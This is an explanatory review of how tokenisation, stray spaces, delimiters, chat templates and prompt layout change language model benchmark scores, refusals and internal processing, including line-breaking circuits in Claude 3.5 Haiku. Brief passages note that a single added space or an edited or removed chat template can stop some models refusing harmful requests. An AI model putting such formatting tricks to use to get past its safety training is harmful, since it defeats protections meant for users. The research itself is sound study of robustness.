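# How whitespace, delimiters and layout change the safety behaviour of language models

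## How spaces and layout reach a language model

A large language model continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece is, picking one and adding it to the passage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Companies that turn such models into chat assistants then give them safety training, which trains them to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers want the model's response to depend on what a request asks for. But the model receives the request in one stream with its spacing, punctuation, line breaks and the labels that mark who is speaking. Changing only these can change the model's score on a test, whether it refuses, and whether a second model that checks responses for safety classifies the response as safe.

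The surface form of a request is its exact wording, spacing and layout. How text enters the model helps explain why surface form matters.

### Tokens and the spaces inside them

A language model works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks, spaces, line breaks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenisers build that vocabulary by counting how often pieces of text occur. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

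The tokeniser also merges spaces into tokens. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are you going to finish that?* that it first splits its sample at the spaces, by convention cutting to the left of each one. Each space therefore stays with the word after it, so a token for a word can begin with a space but never end with one. In *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion*, Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of "I like", which becomes two tokens, "I" and "_like" (the underscore stands for the space). A scheme that kept spaces separate would need three. The main reason for merging spaces is that shorter sequences take less computation to process.

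Attaching spaces to words can give the same word more than one entry in the vocabulary. "Like" may have one entry at the start of a line and another in the middle of a sentence. These entries have unrelated numbers, so the model has to learn from data that they are the same word. *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (2022) proposed giving every space its own token. According to *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026), which tackles the same duplication, modern language models rarely use such fixes.

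English text is full of spaces, but a token consisting of a single space is rare in it. Such tokens appear mainly where the tokeniser has no token that merges the space with neighbouring text. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2025), Lin, Brown and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through six tokenisers and recorded what followed each lone space. For five of the six, the next token was a number at least 96 percent of the time. For Falcon's tokeniser the figure was 53 percent, and most of the remaining tokens were punctuation. A lone space therefore looks like any other space to a human reader, but a model processes it as a separate symbol with its own typical context.

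A single space at the end of a prompt can change how a language model continues it. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", preceded by an opening quotation mark. The tokeniser split this into nine tokens, ending with "_the" (number 262), where the underscore marks a space. GPT-2 gave "_one" (number 530) a probability of 0.98 as the next token and completed the proverb, in which the one-eyed man is king. When the researchers added a space after the final "the", the first nine tokens stayed the same and the space became a tenth (number 220). The token "_one" no longer fitted, because its space was already there. The model would have had to produce "one" without a space (number 505), which had a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about two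 million times lower than that of "_one" before. The most likely continuation became "ills of the world are seen".

For a model that worked on characters, adding the space to the prompt should make "one" slightly more likely, since it rules out continuations such as "they" and "then". The chance of " one" after the original prompt would equal the chance of a space multiplied by the chance of "one" given that space. If the product is 0.98, the second factor must be at least 0.98, because the first cannot exceed 1. GPT-2 gave the opposite result because "one" after "the" had practically always appeared in its training text as token 530, which includes the leading space. A space on its own was therefore evidence that something other than an ordinary word came next.

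Xu and colleagues call this the partial token problem, and it is the reason for the common advice never to end a prompt with a space. It can also occur in the middle of a word. Given "natural language processin", a small Llama model gave the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002, because the whole word has its own token and seeing it in fragments suggests a different word. Delimiters, the characters or tags that separate parts of a prompt, can cause the same problem. The brackets and colon that end the first line of many Python functions often form one token, so a prompt that stops after the closing bracket stops partway through that token. Tokenisers also store runs of several spaces as single tokens, which reduces the number of tokens needed for indented code but can cause the same problem when a prompt ends partway through an indentation.

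Token healing can repair some of this. It removes the last token of the prompt and then allows only continuations that begin with the removed characters, which restores the proverb. Vieira and colleagues show that removing one token is not always enough, since GPT-2 still goes wrong after token healing when given "Hello, worl". They offer a method that instead weighs the different token sequences that match the typed characters.

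### The chat template

A chat assistant does the same thing as any other language model: it continues a sequence of tokens. Before the model sees a conversation, software sets it into a chat template, a fixed frame of role labels, special tokens and line breaks. A special token is a reserved entry in the vocabulary that ordinary text is not meant to produce. Developers use the template during the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, safety training included, so the model learns its behaviour inside that frame. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a conversation with a single question as

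x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ means "followed by". The token b opens a turn and e closes it, r₁ is the label for the user, m is the user's message, and r₂ is the label for the assistant. Only m comes from the person who asks.

Most templates also have a place at the front for system text, which describes the model's situation and gives general instructions. In the template of Vicuna, an open model from 2023, this text briefly describes a chat between a curious user and a polite, helpful assistant. gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight series, uses a more elaborate format. According to OpenAI's guide, the system text gives the current date, the model's knowledge cutoff and the level of reasoning effort, while a separate developer message contains the application developer's instructions.

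Role labels mark who is speaking. Vicuna's labels are plain capitalised words followed by a colon, which any user could type, whereas gpt-oss puts its labels between special tokens. In many formats, a line break after the role label is also part of the template and appears there in every training example, though it is easy to overlook because it looks like mere spacing.

The last piece, r₂, marks the start of the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* warns that without it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The guide also compares two assistants that different developers trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One assistant's frame puts tags around the user's message but has no label for the assistant, while the other's labels every speaker. Either assistant performs much worse when given the other's frame. There is evidence that refusal also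 depends on these few tokens.

In a hosted service, the provider builds the frame. A developer who calls Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, sends structured fields and never sees the finished token sequence. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the caller controls the system text, the user's messages, the assistant's earlier messages (which the caller may have made up) and any strings at which the model should stop writing. Someone who uses a chat product usually controls only the user's messages. Roles also differ in authority. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI, developers and users each have their own level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when their instructions conflict.

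Some hosted services have also let callers write the first words of the response, called a prefill, which the model then continues. An older guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, recommends prefills for controlling the output format, but adds that a prefill ending in a space returns an error. Claude models from version 4.6 on reject prefills, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. A narrow exception lets a caller who switches to another model after a refusal resume the partial response. Callers still control the spaces and line breaks inside a message.

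Whoever runs an open-weight model controls every token. The usual software applies the right template by default, but the operator can edit it, leave parts out or write the assistant's opening words, and no provider can prevent this. Operators can also get the template wrong by accident. Of the open models that Lin and colleagues examined, only four came with a paper that described the template used in training. Experiments that delete a role label are therefore relevant mainly to open models and badly configured software, while those that add a line break to the user's message are relevant to nearly everyone.

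### Refusals and how researchers count them

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Unsafe compliance gives usable help with a harmful request, and over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless one. Many responses fall between these. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) provides for "refusal or safe completion" in some categories, where a safe completion gives whatever help is harmless and leaves out the rest.

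Studies usually report the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful response. Researchers use this name even when there is no attack and the only change is a stray space. The rate means little without the rate for the same requests in the ordinary format, since some models answer many harmful requests anyway. Studies also need to report a measure of over-refusal, because a model that refuses every request gets the best possible attack success rate, 0%.

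The measured attack success rate depends on what counts as a harmful response. The simpler method is to search each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count it as harmful if none appears. Another is to use a safety judge, a model that labels each response safe or unsafe. Jiang and colleagues report both figures, which is good practice because the two can differ widely. If a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60 in standard phrases, gives real help with 25 and produces gibberish for 15, phrase counting gives an attack success rate of 40 percent, while a judge that labels every response correctly gives 25 percent.

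Lin and colleagues checked 80 responses by hand and agreed with their phrase counting on 74. That is accurate enough for large effects, but the errors may not be spread evenly across formats. An odd format can make a model produce more nonsense, which is then counted as a loss of safety. Phrase counting can also mark a response as safe when it opens with an apology and then helps anyway. Safety judges avoid both mistakes in principle, but they are also language models and read each response through a template of their own, so layout may affect their judgements too.

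### The size of a change and the test for meaning

People use "formatting" to mean anything from a single space to a translation. The table orders surface changes by how much of the original text they keep.

| Change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| An added space or punctuation mark | A space after the last word | Every word, the layout and the template |
| A different delimiter or layout | Tags in place of headings; answer options on one line | The words and their order |
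| A changed template | Other role labels, or none | The user's message |
| A different answer format | A single letter or a filled-in form instead of free text | The subject of the request |
| A restyled, translated or encoded text | The request as verse, in another language or in a cipher | At most, what the request asks |

Layout and template are easy to confuse because both put markers around text. The documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing program, treats them as separate steps in *Chat templates*. The prompt format, or layout, arranges the question, the choices and the request for an answer, and the template then wraps the result in the model's conversation structure.

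The rows are ordered by the size of the change, which does not predict its effect. Adding a single space can stop some models from refusing, while others show no visible change. Evidence from one row also does not carry over to the next. A model that ignores extra spaces may still fail on a cipher, and the cause may be different, because the model must first decode the text and may not understand it.

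Most experiments in this field rest on the claim that a change in spacing or layout preserved the meaning. One can test that claim by asking whether a careful reader would accept exactly the same responses to both versions. Counting the altered spaces is not a reliable test, as Python shows, because indentation is part of its grammar. For example, a function might add up a list of numbers in a loop and then return the total. If the return line is level with the start of the loop, the function gives the full sum. If that line is indented four more spaces, it becomes part of the loop, and the function stops after the first number. Yet shrinking each level of indentation in the file from four spaces to two does not change what the program does, although it changes many of the tokens.

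Whether a poem's line breaks matter depends on the task. Running the lines together into a paragraph hardly changes which responses are acceptable when the question is what the poem is about. But it removes the information needed to answer a question about the rhythm or the last word of the third line.

The larger changes in the table pass the test less often than their users tend to assume. Moving a sentence from the user's message into the system text keeps the wording but changes who is speaking, and therefore how much authority the sentence has. Demanding a single letter as the answer rules out refusal, so picking a letter doesn't necessarily mean the model has treated the request as harmless. A faithful translation usually passes. Rewriting is riskier because it can turn a request for working instructions into a request for a story in which somebody follows them, and a response to that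 may contain no usable help.

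## How far benchmark scores move when only the format changes

The effect of formatting is easiest to measure on questions with known answers, because researchers can count how many a model gets right under each format. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined the format spread, which is the difference between a model's best and worst score when only the format of the prompt changes. For formats p₁ to pₙ it is

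spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D)

where D is the set of questions, m(pᵢ, D) is the model's score on them in format pᵢ, and the maximum and minimum run over all n formats. A model that scores 62 percent in its best format and 51 percent in its worst has a spread of 11 points. Because only the two extremes count, a single bad format can produce a large spread, and testing more formats can only raise it.

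### A search through plausible formats

Sclar and colleagues wanted to test formats that an ordinary user might pick without much thought, so they wrote a grammar to generate them. Each format consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Other rules set the spacing between fields, the capitalization of descriptors and the numbering of answer options. Two formats are equivalent if they differ only in separators, spacing, capitalization or numbering. Extra restrictions exclude odd-looking combinations, such as a line break inside a field when all the fields share one line.

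Each prompt was few-shot, with an instruction and either one or five solved examples before the question. The 53 tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 responses for a single task. A common shortcut is to start with one format and keep making small changes that raise the score, but this works only if similar formats have similar scores. Sclar and colleagues checked this with chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy moved steadily up or down along the chain about a third of the time, which is what a random order would give.

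FormatSpread searches for the best and worst formats using Thompson sampling. For each format, it keeps a range of plausible accuracies. It draws one value at random from each range, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's range. It uses half of a fixed number of model responses to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 responses, its estimate of the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was within 1 point of the true value. Dividing the same number of responses equally among the formats left an error of up to 4 points.

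With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. On a task about classifying stereotypes, the smaller LLaMA-2-7B scored 4 percent when a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 83 percent without the colons. Larger models were also sensitive to format. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17 points over 320 formats, and GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points under a different scoring method.

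A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Testing every model in the same format therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, because that format may favour one of them. These results come from 2023 models, several of which had no training as assistants, so they are only a starting point for understanding current models.

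### Thirty characters between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only one character, the delimiter between the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, including the comma, the hash and the ampersand. They put the examples and the question together in the user's message, inside the model's chat template.

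The three benchmarks are all multiple-choice. MMLU covers subjects from history to mathematics, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. The table gives the format spread in points over the thirty delimiters. The figures in brackets, calculated from the paper's full results, are the spreads when the prompt had an extra line naming the delimiter. Gemma was not tested with this line.

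| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 (17.5) | 5.8 (6.4) | 29.1 (46.4) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 (16.5) | 2.6 (1.7) | 40.0 (17.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 (15.7) | 1.8 (6.2) | 5.1 (2.1) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

Some of these spreads depend on a single character. Gemma scored 65 percent on CommonsenseQA with a question mark between the examples and between 79 and 81 percent with every other delimiter. On ARC-Challenge it scored about 70 percent with a line break and 59 to 62 percent with the other delimiters. But on MMLU the scores of all four models were scattered across much of the range, so removing one bad delimiter would not eliminate the spread.

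Su and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on MMLU. It scored 78.6 percent with "@" as the delimiter and 33.0 percent with the question mark, a spread of 45.6 points. Without the question mark and the colon, its two worst delimiters, the spread falls to 17.6 points, close to that of the open models.

Changing the delimiter between examples reversed the ranking of two of the models on MMLU. With a line break, Gemma scored 54.0 percent and Qwen 52.5 percent. With an exclamation mark, Gemma scored 60.2 percent and Qwen 65.0 percent. Both models scored higher with the exclamation mark, but Qwen gained about 12.5 points and Gemma only about 6, which put Qwen ahead.

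When the three smaller models all use the same delimiter, either Gemma or Qwen can come first, depending on the delimiter, but Llama-3.1-8B trails at least one of them under all thirty. Su and colleagues' claim that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead is therefore too strong if all the models must use the same one.

Naming the delimiter in the prompt raised the average score of every model tested. Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7 to 63.9 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9 to 57.8 percent. The spread across delimiters still widened in four of the nine cases in the table, although Su and colleagues describe the higher averages as a gain in robustness. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the spread grew to 46 points because scores rose a great deal with most delimiters but stayed at 28 percent with the underscore.

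They also recommend using a line break or an exclamation mark, which did well across the open models, but the exclamation mark was the third-worst of the thirty delimiters for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on randomly varied delimiters did not help. A small Llama model trained that way had a spread of about 2 points on MMLU, compared with about 1 point after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Both spreads are far smaller than those of the larger models, so large spreads are not inevitable in a model of this kind. But without the model's scores before fine-tuning, it is unclear whether fine-tuning made the spread small.

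To look for a cause, Su and colleagues used a simpler task in which the model finds a key in a list of examples and returns its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the delimiter. They estimated that the right key influenced the response about 25 percent more when line breaks separated the examples than when spaces did. Line breaks are also by far the most common of these delimiters in the one public training set they examined. A familiar separator may therefore help the model find the relevant example, although the influence estimate compared only two delimiters in one model.

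### Added markers that raise scores

Formatting can also improve a model's performance. Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, added a short tag after every sentence in few-shot prompts, and the models copied the pattern in their own reasoning. The largest gains came on DROP, a reading test that requires combining facts from several sentences, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2-7B improved from 38.1 to 50.6 percent on DROP and from 73.9 to 81.7 percent on GSM8K.

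Larger models usually gained less. DeepSeek-V3, with more than 600 billion parameters, gained 4 points on DROP and 0.3 on GSM8K, where it already scored 95 percent. Scores fell in two of the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.2 and 0.3 points.

Only markers that looked clearly structural, such as an abbreviation in angle brackets or a row of hashes, beat the unmarked prompt on every benchmark tested. Ordinary words such as "and" often did worse, presumably because the model could take them for part of the text. Full stops and line breaks gave mixed results. Marking the ends of sentences worked better than inserting the same marker after a fixed number of tokens.

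Liu and colleagues think the marker gives the model a point at which to integrate what it has read before continuing. Other explanations are possible because the marker also changes what the model writes. The researchers scored most responses by exact match and ran the local models without chat templates, so some of the gain could come from answers that were easier to recognise. Fine-tuning offers some further support for their view. A Llama model trained on text with sentence markers beat the same model trained on unmarked text on all seven benchmarks, including a programming test where the score rose from 56.7 to 62.8 percent.

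### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Changing the format can lower a model's score without making the model worse at the task. Suppose the correct option is B and the model replies with the text of that option instead of the letter. A program that looks only for letters will mark the reply wrong. If one format produces such replies more often than another, the scoring method will create a gap between their scores.

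In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four open models on seven benchmarks in five prompt formats, and recorded accuracy and the share of responses from which a program could extract an answer (the extraction rate). Phi-4, a Microsoft model, varied across formats by an average of 76 points in accuracy and by 97 points in extraction rate. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 2.4 and 0.3 points. After controlling for differences between models, benchmarks and formats, Mehta found that extraction rate explained 82 percent of the remaining variation in accuracy.

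Phi-4 did worst when the prompt required JSON, a structured data format. It began 85 percent of these responses with a line that marks a block of code, and the program could extract an answer from fewer than 3 percent of them. Mehta also limited every response to 24 tokens, so a model that began with anything else could reach the limit before giving its answer. The five formats also required different kinds of answer, which is a bigger change than a new delimiter. The 76-point difference is therefore weak evidence about whether Phi-4 knew the answers. Extraction failures don't explain all the effects of format, however, since some formats raised accuracy even when the program could read nearly all the responses.

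For multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and taking the highest. Sclar and colleagues tried both this and exact matching, which required the response to begin with the expected answer. The median spread was 7.5 points when they compared probabilities and 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, with exact matching. On the stereotype task, the format without colons was far ahead when they compared probabilities, but the format with colons led by 61 to 33 percent in their examples of exact matching.

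Scoring a model by the probabilities it gives the answer letters can also be unreliable. A model that is about to write "The answer is B" may give the bare letter B a very low probability, and the ranking of the letters is then a poor guide to its eventual answer. The token for a letter also depends on whether there is a space before it. According to the lm-evaluation-harness documentation, the program normally puts a space before the answer but drops it when the user applies a chat template. Turning on the template therefore changes both the prompt and the token whose probability is measured.

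In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the spread in scores disappears under better scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in twelve prompt formats, which differed in the instruction's wording, the option labels and the way they asked for an answer. A judge model, given the question, decided whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. Human annotators checked a sample and largely agreed with the judge.

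On ARC-Challenge, comparing letter probabilities gave Gemma-2-9B accuracies from 25 to 90 percent across formats, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge also made model rankings more consistent across formats. Hua and colleagues measured this consistency with a correlation that is 1 when rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, it rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scoring already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and the judge made almost no difference.

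Some variation remained even with the judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the four open models was only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark in all twelve formats. The model got 14 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions and 48 percent of the GPQA questions right in some formats and wrong in others. A format that loses some questions may gain others, so the average score can stay steady while individual answers change. Guessing probably accounts for part of the GPQA figure, since a model that does not know the answer may pick a different option for almost any reason.

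Random variation between runs could also explain changes in score, and *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested this explanation for changes in wording. Even with settings meant to make a model give identical output each time, 0.2 to 4.9 percent of answers switched between correct and wrong between runs, compared with up to 16.4 percent between equivalent wordings of the same question. This supports a real effect of wording but does not establish how large the effect of formatting is.

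The work with a judge also does not settle how much of the 16 to 29 points that Su and colleagues found on MMLU would remain under better scoring. For the open models, they compared probabilities, the method that exaggerated the variation in Hua and colleagues' tests, and they report no scores from a judge. For GPT-4o, which did not provide those probabilities, they wrote a new extraction rule because the standard one failed. Some of their spreads may therefore shrink under better scoring. But Hua and colleagues did not vary the delimiter between solved examples, and the key-finding task suggests that this delimiter affects how the model uses the examples.

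Errors of this kind can also produce false findings about training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model seemed to lose 3.0 points in commonsense reasoning, and the loss appeared in all twelve versions of the training. When the researchers asked for only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. Another apparent effect, of 29.8 points, disappeared when they corrected the scoring rule. But asking for only a letter is not a general solution, because it lowered the original model's score on logic questions to 29.6 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. Safety tests that count refusal phrases could produce false findings in the same way.

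### Markdown, JSON and plain text on newer models

Developers commonly format prompts as plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with simple symbols), JSON or YAML (a data format based on indentation). *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) compared these formats on OpenAI models. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7 percent with JSON and 50.0 percent with Markdown. One version of GPT-4 did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2 percent compared with 73.9 percent for JSON.

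The differences between formats are mostly smaller on the stronger models tested in 2026. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) had eleven models write database queries after looking up the database's structure in files written in Markdown, JSON, YAML or a compact format called TOON. Averaged over all the models, accuracy ranged from 72.3 to 75.4 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The spread between formats was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 12.2 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 9.8 and 20.1 points for five open models.

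The total number of trials works out to roughly 100 per model and format, so spreads of about 5 points may be noise. Llama 4 Maverick scored 71 percent with Markdown and 51 percent with JSON, a gap that is harder to attribute to noise. The overall average does not show this gap because different models scored best with different formats.

Strong models can still be sensitive to format on some tasks. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models in four prompt formats on 50 problems about how electricity flows through a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was three times as large with JSON, its worst format, as with a narrative, its best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst with the narrative, where its average error was 1.4 times that in its best format. With only 50 problems, a few bad answers could greatly affect these averages.

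*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested whether Markdown helps models follow long lists of instructions. Five models received lists of 10 to 160 instructions in Markdown or plain text. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of instructions followed never differed by more than 1.2 points between the two layouts, and the better layout depended on the number of instructions. Gemini Flash did 5.1 points better with Markdown at 80 instructions and 1.7 points worse at 120. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters showed the clearest pattern. It did better with plain text at five of the six list lengths, including by 4.8 points at 160 instructions.

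## How much of a model is devoted to formatting

There appears to be no published estimate of how much of a language model is devoted to formatting. Changing one delimiter can move a benchmark score by many points, which might suggest that the share is large. Researchers have measured how much of a model a few individual skills use, such as predicting where a line of text ends. These measurements do not add up to a total, but they show how models process layout and which behaviours that processing affects.

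### Four meanings of capacity

The share of a model devoted to formatting depends on what one counts. One could count parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, since some of them might serve mainly to process layout. One could also count dimensions of the model's activations, the list of numbers it computes for each token and updates at each layer. A list of 4,000 numbers has 4,000 dimensions, and information about layout might need only a few of them. Researchers can also break activations down into features, directions that each respond to one recognisable property of the text, and count those that respond to formatting. A fourth option is to use the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Part of the improvement during training comes from predicting spaces, line breaks and markup, and that part could in principle be expressed as a percentage of the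 total.

No published work appears to sort a model's parameters by whether they process formatting. The closest results concern neurons, units that each compute one number within a layer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to find what share of its neurons each must keep for every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. These figures cover everything the model does with a token, not just formatting.

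Sorting neurons by function may be feasible. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a short description can capture what a neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. But the same neuron can be useful in unrelated texts. For example, one neuron in a Llama model helped produce the name John for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. A count of formatting neurons would therefore have to consider each use separately.

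Researchers have measured the dimensions and features that individual skills use. Their evidence about the training loss is indirect and comes from removing a formatting skill and recording which predictions got worse.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a formatting skill. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width, which is common in source code, old emails and court rulings. Haiku's input includes neither the line width nor the number of characters in each token. The researchers rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting the breaks with high probability at every width.

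Their main example has a width of 50 characters. The current line has reached 42 characters, and the likely continuation, "aluminum" with a space before it and a full stop after it, needs ten. The rule for breaking the line is

w > k − c

where w is the length of the next word, k the line width and c the number of characters so far. Here 10 is greater than 50 − 42, so the line should break, and Haiku gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

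The count c appears in Haiku's early layers. Gurnee and colleagues searched a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that track it, each active over a range of positions. For instance, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. In most positions, two features are active at once, and their relative strengths narrow down the count.

The researchers also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. With only one dimension, all 150 counts would lie on a straight line, and the highest would need very large values to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. Such large values cause problems elsewhere in the model. A curve can keep neighbours apart while all the values stay at a similar size.

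Haiku counts the characters in a line with attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the previous line break and contributes a low estimate, based on an average of about four characters per token. Further into the line, it attends to recent tokens and contributes a higher estimate, adjusted for whether those tokens are longer or shorter than average. The heads switch at different distances from the line break, so the sum of their estimates is more accurate than any single estimate. Five heads in the first layer together explain 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97 percent.

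Other features, active on the line-break tokens, record the width of the line that has just ended. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current character count. An attention head transforms the activations of the current token and the earlier tokens, then attends most to the earlier token that best matches the current one. A boundary head in effect rotates the curve of counts so that each count matches a slightly larger width. It therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish these cases.

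The model's later layers combine the number of characters left on the line with the prediction of the next word. Some features are active only when the likely next word is too long to fit, and they make a line break more probable. Others are active when the word just fits, and they make a break less probable. The model represents the remaining space and the word's length in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, such a boundary ranked a true line break above a position without one 91 percent of the time.

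Activations can contain information that has no effect on the output, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the count. When they set the count's dimensions to zero in an early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In another test, they replaced the activations for 42 characters in the "aluminum" example with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line.

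The researchers also used their account to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the example, without changing the line's length, diverted these heads' attention from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers then tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption were mainly code symbols or delimiters. The model is probably applying a pattern from code files to ordinary prose. Other delimiters could have side effects for the same reason.

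The character count alone takes up ten features out of 10 million, or one in a million. Haiku has other groups of features for line widths, remaining space, word lengths, the decision to break, and the rows and columns of Markdown tables. Dimensions are no easier to add up, because several kinds of information can share them. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that grouped the predictions of a model with only 70 million parameters by the skill they seemed to need. Line breaking was among the top 400 groups, so even a very small model learns it, but the ranking doesn't show how much of the loss it accounts for.

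### What open models reproduce

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated part of this work on open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model's most likely next token contained a line break where one belonged. They also trained probes, simple models that predict one property from the activations, to recover the character count at each layer.

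| Model | Line breaks predicted | Variation in the count explained by the best probe | Layer of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 74% | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 36% | 6 |

Larger models are not always better at predicting line breaks. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 percent of them, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky attribute such gaps mainly to how much formatted text the models saw in training, which is plausible, but they did not test it. To predict line breaks well, a model also needs more than a count that a probe can read. The probe worked slightly better on the smaller of the two Pythia models, even though that model predicted little more than half as many line breaks as the larger one.

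The curve and the features that respond to a limited range of positions also appeared in the open models, but the details differed from Haiku's. The count was easiest to read between layers 3 and 18 rather than at the very start, and in most models three dimensions captured at least 94 percent of the variation among the averages. Sinii and Balagansky did not look for boundary heads or alter any activations, so their results do not establish that these models break lines the way Haiku does.

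Two other studies provide causal evidence. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined how two Gemma models and one Qwen model represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. The representation was a simple curve when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself, but more complicated or incoherent when it had to combine information from several positions. Copying activations from one run into another confirmed that they carried information the task needed. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small model only to predict line breaks. Removing the dimensions that represented the count had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

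### Punctuation as a store of context

A character count is information about layout. Punctuation tokens may also hold information about the content of the text before them. If they do, removing them could change more than the text's appearance.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much each token's activations reveal about the preceding text by training a copy of the model to reconstruct that text from a single token's activations. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. They then deleted punctuation or stop words (common words such as "and" and "the") from the questions in two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong-4k. BABILong-4k scatters the facts needed for an answer through as many as 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. The table shows how many points each model lost.

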